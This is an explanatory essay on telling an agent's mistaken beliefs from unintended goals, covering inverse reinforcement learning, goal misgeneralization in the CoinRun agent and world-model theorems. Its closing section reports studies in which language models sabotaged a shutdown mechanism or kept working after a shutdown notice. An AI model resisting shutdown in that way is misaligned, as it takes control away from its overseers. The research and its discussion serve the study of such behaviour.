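The ambiguity shrinks if the observer already knows either the agent's beliefs or its desires. In a further experiment, Baker and colleagues told 176 people how an agent ranked three food carts, showed them the agent's path but not the carts, and asked where the carts were. The ratings again correlated with the model's at 0.91. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, instead fixed the beliefs. One hundred people watched a player collect keys from boxes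 to unlock doors and reach one of four gems. The player knew what was in the boxes, but the viewers didn't. If she needed a blue key and walked past box 1, viewers concluded that she believed there was no blue key in it. The model's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. Because the model assumes that the player has complete knowledge, it can't distinguish "she believes there is a key in the box" from "there is a key in the box", so it can't infer that she is mistaken.

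### Inferring a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, an observer watches an agent and infers its reward function. The observer knows the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, and the probability that each action will take it from one state to another. She also assumes that the agent's policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would bring it more reward in the long run.

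Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's basic theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state, P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 by which the agent discounts reward for each step of delay. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state by following its policy. The inequality therefore means the agent never gains by taking some other action once and then returning to its policy.

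Many reward functions satisfy this condition for any given policy. One is R = 0, because every policy is optimal when there is no reward anywhere. Like a utility function, R also has no natural zero or scale. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities representational. They are harmless except for R = 0, which describes an agent that cares about nothing.

A more serious ambiguity, which they call experimental, arises because one environment may not test the agent enough. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also like a square y that happens to lie on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. Suppose y is four steps away, and the agent goes to x when x is ten steps away but settles for y when x is eleven steps away. If the agent discounts rewards by a fifth for each step, its reward for y must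 be between 0.8⁷ and 0.8⁶ times its reward for x, or about 21 to 26 percent.

Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could build any environment would need only a few to recover an agent's rewards. She first pairs off the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other, which halves the number of candidates for the best state each time. She finds the worst state the same way. For each remaining state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. If it prefers a state to a 50 percent chance of the best but not to a 75 percent chance, the state lies between half and three quarters of the way from worst to best, and she tries 62.5 percent next. One environment can test every state at once, so with 1,024 states, about 30 environments would be enough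 to place each state to within a thousandth of the distance between worst and best. The reward functions that remain are equivalent, because they differ only in their zero and scale.

Real experimenters have less power than this. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid. The best inference from a single maze misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5, when the best square was worth 10. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible effectively reduced such errors.

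The result depends on the agent planning optimally and knowing the odds of every gamble. Suppose that an agent values a state at one third of the way from worst to best, but perceives the square root of the true odds, as Herold and Netzer's model allows. It will be indifferent between staying in that state and a gamble with a true chance of one in five of reaching the best state, because it sees odds of 1 to 4 as odds of 1 to 2. However often the experimenter repeats her procedure, she will wrongly conclude that the state is one fifth of the way up, much as a theorist who ignored state-dependent utility misread Mr. Smith's bets.

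### The perverse planner

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the observer no longer knows how well the agent plans. The paper describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases, limits and mistakes. The observer sees the policy π, and may even know what the agent would do in every possible situation. She has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

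Far too many do. Take someone who eats lunch whenever he can.

| Kind of planner | Reward for eating | Reward for skipping lunch | How he chooses | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good planner | 1 | −1 | Takes the act with the higher reward | Eats |
| Perverse planner | −1 | 1 | Takes the act with the lower reward | Eats |
| Planner that ignores reward | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed list of acts | Eats |

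The same trick works for any planner, good or bad. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so a person's real planner and reward function always have a reversed twin that produces exactly the same policy. Law's hominid reversed each of his inferences and went wrong whenever the reversals failed to cancel, but a perverse planner with a reversed reward function always has exactly two reversals, which cancel in every situation. And since the fixed list can be paired with any reward function whatever, behavior alone rules out no reward function at all. Amin and Singh's remedy, more environments, is useless here, because the two descriptions agree in all of them.

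An assistant that had to act on such an inference could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a "no free lunch" theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who measured harm as regret. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent could have obtained and the reward it got. For any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

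Suppose the best the assistant could do for someone with reward function R is worth 10, and the worst is worth −10. For someone with −R, the best and worst actions trade places. If the assistant does something worth v to the first person, it is worth −v to the second. Its regret is therefore 10 − v if the person has R and 10 + v if the person has −R. These add up to 20, so at least one is 10 or more. Doing nothing in particular (v = 0) makes both regrets 10, and no policy can guarantee a lower regret.

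### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually choose the simplest of the theories that fit their data, but simplicity gives the observer almost no reason to prefer R to −R. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. On this measure, the reversed twin, which wants the opposite of everything it pursues, is hardly more complicated than the original, because it adds only two minus signs.

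A preference for simpler descriptions may even favor the planner that ignores reward and follows a fixed list of actions. Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy can together compute it, so their combined description can't be much shorter than a million bits. The fixed list is the policy with a short label attached, and might need only 100 more bits. A realistic description also has to specify which of the person's acts are mistakes. If that takes another 10,000 bits, and the observer halves a description's probability for each extra bit, the realistic description is 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times less probable than the list.

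That last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about how much detail a realistic description would need. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really wanted would have to include the size of the effect for each kind of good. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. This is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that no short formula separates mistakes from preferences. Even if someone found such a formula, the problem of the reversed twin would remain.

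Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Penalizing descriptions that take a long time to run would not rule out the fixed list, which runs as fast as the policy. A limit on the complexity of the reward function would still allow a reward of zero, which is as simple as a reward function can be. A limit on the complexity of the planner would still allow one that always takes the act with the highest immediate reward, which is almost as simple. That planner will reproduce any policy if the reward function gives 1 for each act the person performs and 0 for the rest. If the planner and the reward function had to be equally complex, a contrived pair could use the list in some situations and the tailor-made rewards in others. A programming language could be designed to make the realistic description the shortest, but its designer would already need to know which description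 is realistic.

They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational behavior. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Even the weak assumption that people seldom choose what is worst by their own standards lets the observer rule out the perverse planner, although a great many other planners remain.

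Evidence other than behavior may help too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house. She will win unless Bob has the one pair of cards that gives him four tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and trust the odds. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and trust his confidence. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, and yet Alice plans well on either account, because her beliefs are opposite as well. If Alice were a computer program, one could look at its code:

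- A program that wants money estimates its chance of winning from the cards, and calls if the chance is above one half.
- A program that wants Bob to win estimates its chance from Bob's behavior, and calls if the chance is below one half.

Reading the code this way assumes that a variable labeled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning, and a human brain has no such labels. If Alice were human, we would wait for a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. The same test distinguished Dora from Emil, and it works if Alice plans sensibly and wants the same thing in both hands.

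### Holding the planner fixed

One could respond to Armstrong and Mindermann by insisting that the agent plans perfectly. This is enough if the observer also knows what the agent believes about its environment, as Amin and Singh assume. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider an observer who lacks this knowledge. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as an agent is a stance an observer can choose to take. In their framework, the observer attributes to a system a belief about which environment it is in and a goal in that environment. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy gives it the best possible chance of reaching the goal in that environment.

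They prove that every deterministic (non-random) policy is the only optimal policy for some attribution. In the proof, whatever the system does, the observer can say it believes that any departure from that behavior would ruin its chances forever. This description fits a thermostat as well as it fits a person. So assuming perfect planning limits the possible goals no more than assuming known beliefs does by itself.

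One of their examples shows how a goal can look like a belief. An agent cares only about succeeding at least once. If it has already succeeded, it is in room X, and if it has failed, it is in room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart, but it has a 90 percent chance of being in X. Button A would bring another success in X, and button B would bring a first success in Y. The agent should press B, because it gains nothing from a second success. An observer could say that the agent thinks it is in Y, or that it thinks it is probably in X but doesn't care what happens there. McGregor and colleagues show that both kinds of description can stay consistent as the agent gathers evidence, provided that the beliefs in the first kind are updated as if the agent had not yet succeeded.

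They regard this freedom as a strength of their approach because they do not claim to discover what a system really believes. But they acknowledge that the framework gives no way to tell which attributions are better or more natural. They suspect the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can compute, which would fit Armstrong and Mindermann's point that choosing between attributions requires something beyond the behavior.

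### Known tasks

An experimenter who sets the task has some idea of what people want and can concentrate on what they believe. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They looked for false beliefs about how the spacecraft moves that would make the player's actions nearly optimal.

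With a single task, the method can infer a belief much like the cat lover's. If the player is always trying to reach the same spot, any action makes sense for someone who believes that every action leads there. Reddy and colleagues therefore used nine landing sites. A belief that every thruster leads to the left of the screen might explain an attempt to land on the left, but it would not explain the same player's attempts to land on the right. They also tried limiting the beliefs the method could attribute to the player to ones that resemble the true physics.

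Twelve people played the game, and most crashed often. They seemed to underestimate gravity, and the beliefs that best explained their actions fit a slower game. Reddy and colleagues then used these beliefs to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the computer worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and fired the thruster that would take it there. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale for whether their intended actions were carried out, their average rating was 5.25 with help and 2.75 without.

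The inference depends on assuming that players want to land where they are told to and that they plan almost perfectly given their beliefs. The success of the help suggests that the inferred beliefs were close to something real about the players, though perhaps not their beliefs. Someone who knew the physics perfectly but had slow reactions might also play as though the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues note that people may know the true physics but plan with a simplified version because the true one is too hard to use. In a separate simulation, a method that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together, without known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than theirs. They connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

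Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use known tasks without describing the person's beliefs or planning. They train a neural network on many examples of behavior paired with the reward function behind it, so that the network learns to infer the reward function directly from behavior. In one test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching toward the goal without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations got no closer to the goal.

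This approach can work even when demonstrators act against their goals. Schwarzer and colleagues included demonstrators who reached for the wrong place, at the extreme the mirror image of the right one, and found that the network did well as long as the demonstrations still identified the goal. If all the training examples come from planners that act against their rewards, and those rewards are known, the network learns to reverse the behavior in its training examples.

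The method would make the opposite mistake if it had learned from ordinary people and was then applied to a perverse planner, because it assumes that the behavior it interprets comes from the same distribution as the behavior it learned from. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the inferred reward approaches the average of the reward functions that could explain the behavior. If half the demonstrators were good planners with reward R and the other half were perverse planners with −R, that average would be zero everywhere. The method also needs the true rewards for its training examples. These are easy to get in a simulator, but nobody has a list of people's true desires to train on, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave estimating them to future work.

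### Mistakes or missing information

Economists have worked on a version of the same problem for decades under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their August 2026 review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust compare the two fields and find that they have arrived at very similar mathematics. Researchers in both fields assume that people choose to maximize expected reward, given their beliefs about the results of their actions. They also face the difficulty that several reward functions can explain the same choices.

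The fields share a formula for choices that look partly random, in which the probability of an act rises with its value:

P(act) ∝ exp(β × value of the act),

where a larger β means that the best act is chosen more reliably. Baker and colleagues use it for the student's steps, and they interpret the randomness as occasional lapses. Economists usually interpret it as a sign of their own ignorance. If a commuter takes the slower road one day in five, he may be making a mistake, or he may have an errand that the researcher knows nothing about. The formula fits his choices equally well in both cases, but he is an imperfect planner in the first and a perfect one in the second.

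According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Hong and others showed in 2023 that when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of how people choose can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. That is a worst case, and inverse reinforcement learning can still be useful in practice. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24 percent.

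A route recommendation can be good even if the inferred preferences are partly wrong, because many combinations of belief and desire predict the same route. The error matters when the recommender has information that the driver lacks. Suppose a driver avoids a bridge because he wrongly believes it is always jammed. A model that assumes drivers have accurate traffic information will infer that he dislikes the bridge and keep sending him the long way around. That would be good advice if he did dislike the bridge, but this driver would rather be told that it isn't always jammed.

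## A game-playing agent trained to reach a coin

Researchers who train an artificial agent choose its rewards, decide which situations it meets, and can examine every number in its network, but they may still be unable to tell whether it has a false belief or the wrong goal. The best-known example is an agent that learned to play a simple video game called CoinRun.

### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

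Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was elsewhere. The agent still avoided obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin and often ran straight past it.

The agent's behavior is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system keeps its abilities in new conditions but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The system's goal is what its behavior is directed at, and has the role that desire has in people and animals.

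The agent still picks up many coins because they lie in its path. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. That small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Placing it at random more often made this more likely still. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere.

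Slightly varying the reward's position in training does not always stop an agent from relying on location. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. It kept relying on location until the region in which the cheese could appear during training was quite large. A third agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with many chests and few keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such substitute goals are easier to learn when they come up more often than the reward.

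### A wrong expectation or a wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent's goal as moving right. But there are at least three ways to explain why it runs past the coin.

- **The coin seeker** has the coin as its goal, but its world model wrongly places the coin at the end of the level.
- **The end seeker** has the end of the level as its goal and is right about where that is.
- **The rule follower** has no separate goal and world model. It responds to each image on the screen by a rule such as "go right and jump over obstacles".

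All three would have done equally well in training, where the coin seeker's expectation was true. Langosco and colleagues sometimes describe the failure in a way that fits the coin seeker, as when they write that an agent might not recognize a coin that has moved.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't settle the matter. It compares the probability that an agent was competently pursuing some reward with the probability that a "device" with no goal produced the same path by mapping observations to actions. They tested this on a small grid, using scripted paths that kept leading to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The first explanation received a probability of more than 99.9 percent. But the devices could respond only to the kind of square in front of them, and one that also responded to its own position could have produced the same paths. The calculation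 also left out agents with false beliefs about where their goal is, so it could not have detected an agent that was seeking the coin but was wrong about its location.

Further tests can narrow the choice. The three explanations predict roughly the following.

| Test | Coin seeker | End seeker | Rule follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in plain view halfway along | Takes it, if it recognizes it | Runs past | Runs past |
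| End wall that the agent can walk through | Stops at the wall | Stops at the wall | Keeps going right |
| Start between two end walls, with a coin beside the left one | Goes left | Goes to either wall | Goes right |

The first test, which is the original experiment, counts against the coin-seeker explanation, because an agent that saw a coin in front of it should stop expecting one at the end. The explanation works only if the agent also makes a second error, such as recognizing a coin only when it is next to a wall. The third test would check for that error.

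Langosco and colleagues also ran the second test. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time. With a small change, either the coin-seeker or the end-seeker explanation can account for this result. Perhaps the coin seeker expects the coin to be farther right wherever the seeker is, or the end seeker's goal is to get as far right as possible. As with Plantinga's dieter, each new test requires another change to the explanation.

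A person who expected a coin at the end and found none would turn back to look for it. This test doesn't work on the CoinRun agent, which has no memory and sees only one frame at a time, so it can't remember passing a coin. If it expects the coin to be at the end, that expectation must be a fixed result of its training.

Training the agent on randomly placed coins does not reveal what was wrong with it either. When the elder told Emil how many tigers were hungry, he changed Emil's beliefs without changing his desires. But training can change any part of the network, so an agent that starts to collect randomly placed coins may have acquired a better expectation or a different goal.

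### Inside the network

Langosco and colleagues also looked at the agent's network. It has two parts, an actor and a critic, which share the layers that process the image. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates help improve the actor.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then calculated how strongly each part of the image affected the estimate. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although the coin may have had some effect.

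They conclude that the critic values the wall instead of the coin. But the critic's output is a prediction of reward, so it could equally be described as falsely expecting a reward at the wall, which sounds like the coin seeker's mistake. The actor, however, does not behave accordingly. In levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going. No single pair of a goal and a world model fits both the actor and the critic. This is some evidence for the rule follower, or at least against treating the whole network as one agent with one expectation.

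A more direct experiment would be to find where the network represents the coin's position, change that representation, and see whether the agent goes somewhere else. Researchers have done something similar with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), the network represented the state of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, its predictions changed to match. The CoinRun agent may have no usable representation of the coin's position, in which case the question of what it believes about the coin may have no answer.

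### Competence requires a world model

Whatever its goal is, the CoinRun agent gets past obstacles that would stop an agent with no idea what its moves do. More generally, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate world model, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy alone.

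The environment is assumed to have a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and the agent is assumed to be able to get from any state to any other. The agent is also assumed to have at least two actions, see the full state of the environment and never choose at random.

It also receives a goal, which is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has δ = 0, and one that succeeds half as often as it could has δ = 0.5.

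The proof uses goals that amount to bets. Suppose a jump across a certain gap succeeds 70 percent of the time. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press A, then make ten jumps and clear the gap at most k times,
- press B, then make ten jumps and clear the gap more than k times.

The chance of clearing the gap at most six times is 35 percent, and at most seven times, 62 percent. A perfect agent therefore presses B when k is 6 or less and A when k is 7 or more. Someone who saw it switch at 7 could infer that a jump succeeds between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. With a hundred jumps, this range would be only about one percentage point wide. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so its choices are less informative.

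Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another state, and P̂ the observer's estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent becomes more competent or its goals become deeper. The table gives the largest possible error, in percentage points, when P is 50 percent.

| Depth of goals (n) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
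|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| 1,001 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 10,001 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must have a quite accurate world model if it maintains that rate on very long tasks. The formula covers every level of competence, so it is loose for the best agents. For nearly perfect agents with deep goals, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

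If an event happens only once in a thousand tries, the formula allows an error of about 0.45 percentage points at a depth of 101, even for a perfect agent. That is more than four times the event's true probability, so the agent could ignore the event altogether.

Richens and colleagues show that if an agent only has to achieve goals on its next step, you can't tell from even perfect performance how likely any transition is. Such a short-sighted agent only has to know which action is best. If jumping is more likely than walking to get it across the gap, it should jump, whether jumps succeed 90 percent of the time or 40 percent. An agent needs the actual probabilities only when it has to weigh one series of steps against another.

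The result also seems to hold for agents less competent than the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some of its goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of the agents. The models recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

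### Adapting to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem is about agents that keep one goal while conditions change. For example, a doctor who knows only that fever and infection go together can diagnose ordinary patients. In a ward where everyone has taken a drug that lowers fever, she also has to know that the drug removes the symptom but not the infection.

In this setting, the agent learns what has changed and must choose well without further practice. The changes include fixing or shifting the value of any variable in the environment and random mixtures of such changes. If the agent chooses perfectly under all of them, an observer can almost always recover every causal relation among the variables that affect the agent's utility, including variables the agent cannot see. If its choices are slightly worse, the observer recovers an approximate causal model, which may leave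 out weak causes.

Richens and colleagues compared the two theorems and found that adapting to new conditions takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent can plan well if it knows how each action changes two features of its surroundings, even if it doesn't know which feature affects the other. Once something interferes with one of the features, the agent needs to know which affects the other.

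Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do. The 2024 theorem also assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function, which makes it less useful for explaining CoinRun than it first appears. The CoinRun agent learned that the coin and the end of the level go together, then failed when the coin was somewhere else. An observer who already knew the agent's utility function would know whether it was after the coin.

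### Extensions and criticisms

Several papers from 2026 examine how much the 2025 theorem depends on its assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided δ is below 0.5, because at 0.5 an agent could toss a coin before every bet and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that, for agents that do not randomize, goals with two options are enough, such as "clear the gap three times in a row or miss it twice in a row."

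Surprisingly, his proof also covers agents that cannot see which state they are in. Such an agent can move at random until it has made enough jumps, so it only has to place the right bet at the start. It may then achieve its goal without knowing it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the real states. If goals concerned only what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result, because moving at random would no longer be a good strategy.

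Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that agents do well on average over a set of bets, which fits Richens and colleagues' experiments better than the original theorem did. Nayebi proves that agents that see only part of their environment need memory to perform well. If two histories call for clearly different bets, the agent's memory has to distinguish them.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to requiring the same level of competence for every goal. They prove that any imperfect agent that chooses actions based only on its current state and goal will fall short of any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it means that few real agents will meet the theorem's conditions for very deep goals. An agent may do most things very well but be very bad at one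 step that it seldom needs.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If the agent bets well enough on a particular jump, they can put an upper bound on the error in its model of that jump, even if it does badly at everything else. For a jump that succeeds 70 percent of the time, with ten attempts and δ = 0.1, their formula gives a bound of about 8 percentage points. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can be used to check an agent's model but not to learn about the world from that model.

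### What the theorem does for the reply to Plantinga

Critics of Plantinga replied that false beliefs cannot keep producing useful behavior as situations vary. They argued mostly from examples, such as Freddy and his rock. The 2025 theorem supports them with a proof that does not assume that an agent's errors are independent or that the agent is rational. Law's hominid, who expects the opposite of what experience suggests, would bet against any jump that usually succeeds. He could not be competent at goals of this kind unless something else reversed his choices.

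The theorem is about agents that can pursue many goals on request, though, and natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction. Hominids had to do many things to survive, but perhaps not enough to require an accurate model of everything around them.

The result also concerns the information in a policy, not how the agent represents it. Plantinga's tribe could place every bet correctly while believing that the gap was a witch. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown how an agent uses its world model, or what it knows in any deeper sense.

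The most important limit is that the experimenter sets a goal and assumes that the agent pursues it and nothing else. Suppose an agent believes that jumps succeed only half the time, when the true figure is 70 percent, but each additional successful jump in a run makes achieving its goal 7/3 times as valuable to it. This agent places exactly the bets that an accurate agent would, by the same exchange that let Emil match Dora. The experimenter recovers the figure of 70 percent from the agent's policy, even though the agent doesn't believe it.

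Richens and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem for recovering an agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true. It assumes that the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model. If an agent believed that jumps succeed 40 percent of the time and pursued the goals it was given, it would switch from B to A at 4, and the observer would discover its mistake. The observer would still misjudge the agent with the unusual preference for successful jumps, concluding that it believes they succeed 70 percent of the time.

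Inverse reinforcement learning takes an agent's world model as known and infers its goal, which Amin and Singh could identify only by varying the environment. Richens and colleagues instead infer the world model from known goals, and they must vary those goals to identify it. Neither method recovers both the goal and the world model from behavior alone.

The CoinRun agent does not take goals as input, so the theorem does not apply directly. Its skill suggests that it has accurate information about jumps and obstacles, which it needed in every level. But as Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between things that its goals never test. In the original training levels, going to the coin and going to the end of the level always earned the same reward.

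## Language models: a mistaken belief or an unwanted goal

A language model is a network trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and, increasingly, to carry out tasks on a computer. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it often writes out its reasoning before it acts, and it responds to what people tell it. Researchers can therefore give it new information without retraining it, as the elder did when telling Emil how many tigers there were, and see whether its behavior changes.

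People disagree about whether such a system has beliefs or goals. A superficialist could find much evidence for them, because a model can use one piece of information in many tasks and change its plans when that information changes. Skeptics answer that the model may only be continuing a text plausibly. An entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* discusses the idea that Claude, the company's model, is something like a character in a story that an AI generates. On that view, any beliefs and goals would be the character's. Another entry examines whether models that fail are pursuing goals nobody intended or taking actions that further no goal. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a small model chose between KEEP and STOP in invented shutdown scenarios. The paper warns that choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive or an intention.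 Both sides can still investigate which information and instructions a model's behavior depends on.

### Carrying on after a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, gave models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working. A model might do this if it understood its instructions and wanted to survive, or if it had no interest in survival but believed that solving the problems was its most important instruction.

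Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes an attempt to tell these explanations apart by rewording the instructions. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| The next request will shut you down | 7% |
| The same, with a warning beforehand to allow any shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
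| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Shut down, after the answers are already in | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all of their 500 runs with each of the last three versions.

The model was scored as complying only if its very next action was to ask for the next problem, so a model that tried to hand in its answers early counted as failing. The 7 percent in the first row therefore does not mean that 93 percent of runs ended in sabotage. In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or save its work. The researchers conclude that the behavior came from conflicting instructions more than from a drive to survive.

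The clearer instructions corrected two possible mistakes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each correction contributed. They specified which instruction had priority and that the model should accept the shutdown by asking for the next problem. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes did nothing because it thought that was how to accept the shutdown. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

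A simple calculation indicates how strong a desire to survive these results can rule out. Let q be the probability the model gives to the reading on which shutdown has priority, V the value it places on following whichever instruction has priority, and s the value it places on staying switched on. Allowing the shutdown has an expected value of qV, and resisting it has (1 − q)V + s. The model therefore allows it when

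q > 1/2 + s/(2V).

A model with no interest in survival resists if q is 0.4. A model that reads its instructions better, with q at 0.6, also resists if it values survival 40 percent as much as following the instruction that has priority, because that raises its threshold to 0.7. Clear instructions bring q close to 1, so both models comply. Such instructions would expose only a model that valued survival more than following instructions. The version in which the model had already submitted its answers has the same limitation.

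A weaker desire to survive would be easiest to detect when q is close to the threshold. The researchers would therefore have learned more by adding the threat to wipe the model to the ambiguous instructions, but they added it only to the clear ones. They accept that their results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and think this environment is too sensitive to wording to measure one.

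Some commenters on the study thought it overlooked a third explanation. A model that only wants to finish its math problems, and correctly believes that a shutdown would prevent this, has a reason to resist without misreading anything. On this account, clear instructions work because the model gives them more weight than finishing the problems, and the reason to resist may become stronger as models take on longer tasks. According to one reply, the model might resist for the sake of its present task, but this is not evidence of a general tendency to preserve itself. Another commenter doubted that the original warning was very ambiguous, since a student told to let someone take his pen during a math quiz would not hide it.

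Later results partly agree with the study. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a larger experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with thirteen models. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time after a more explicit instruction, but only 2 percent when told that shutdown came before "literally any other instruction". Thorstad thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4 and that clearer instructions might remove what remains. But Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4, so its result is weak evidence about the model that resisted most.

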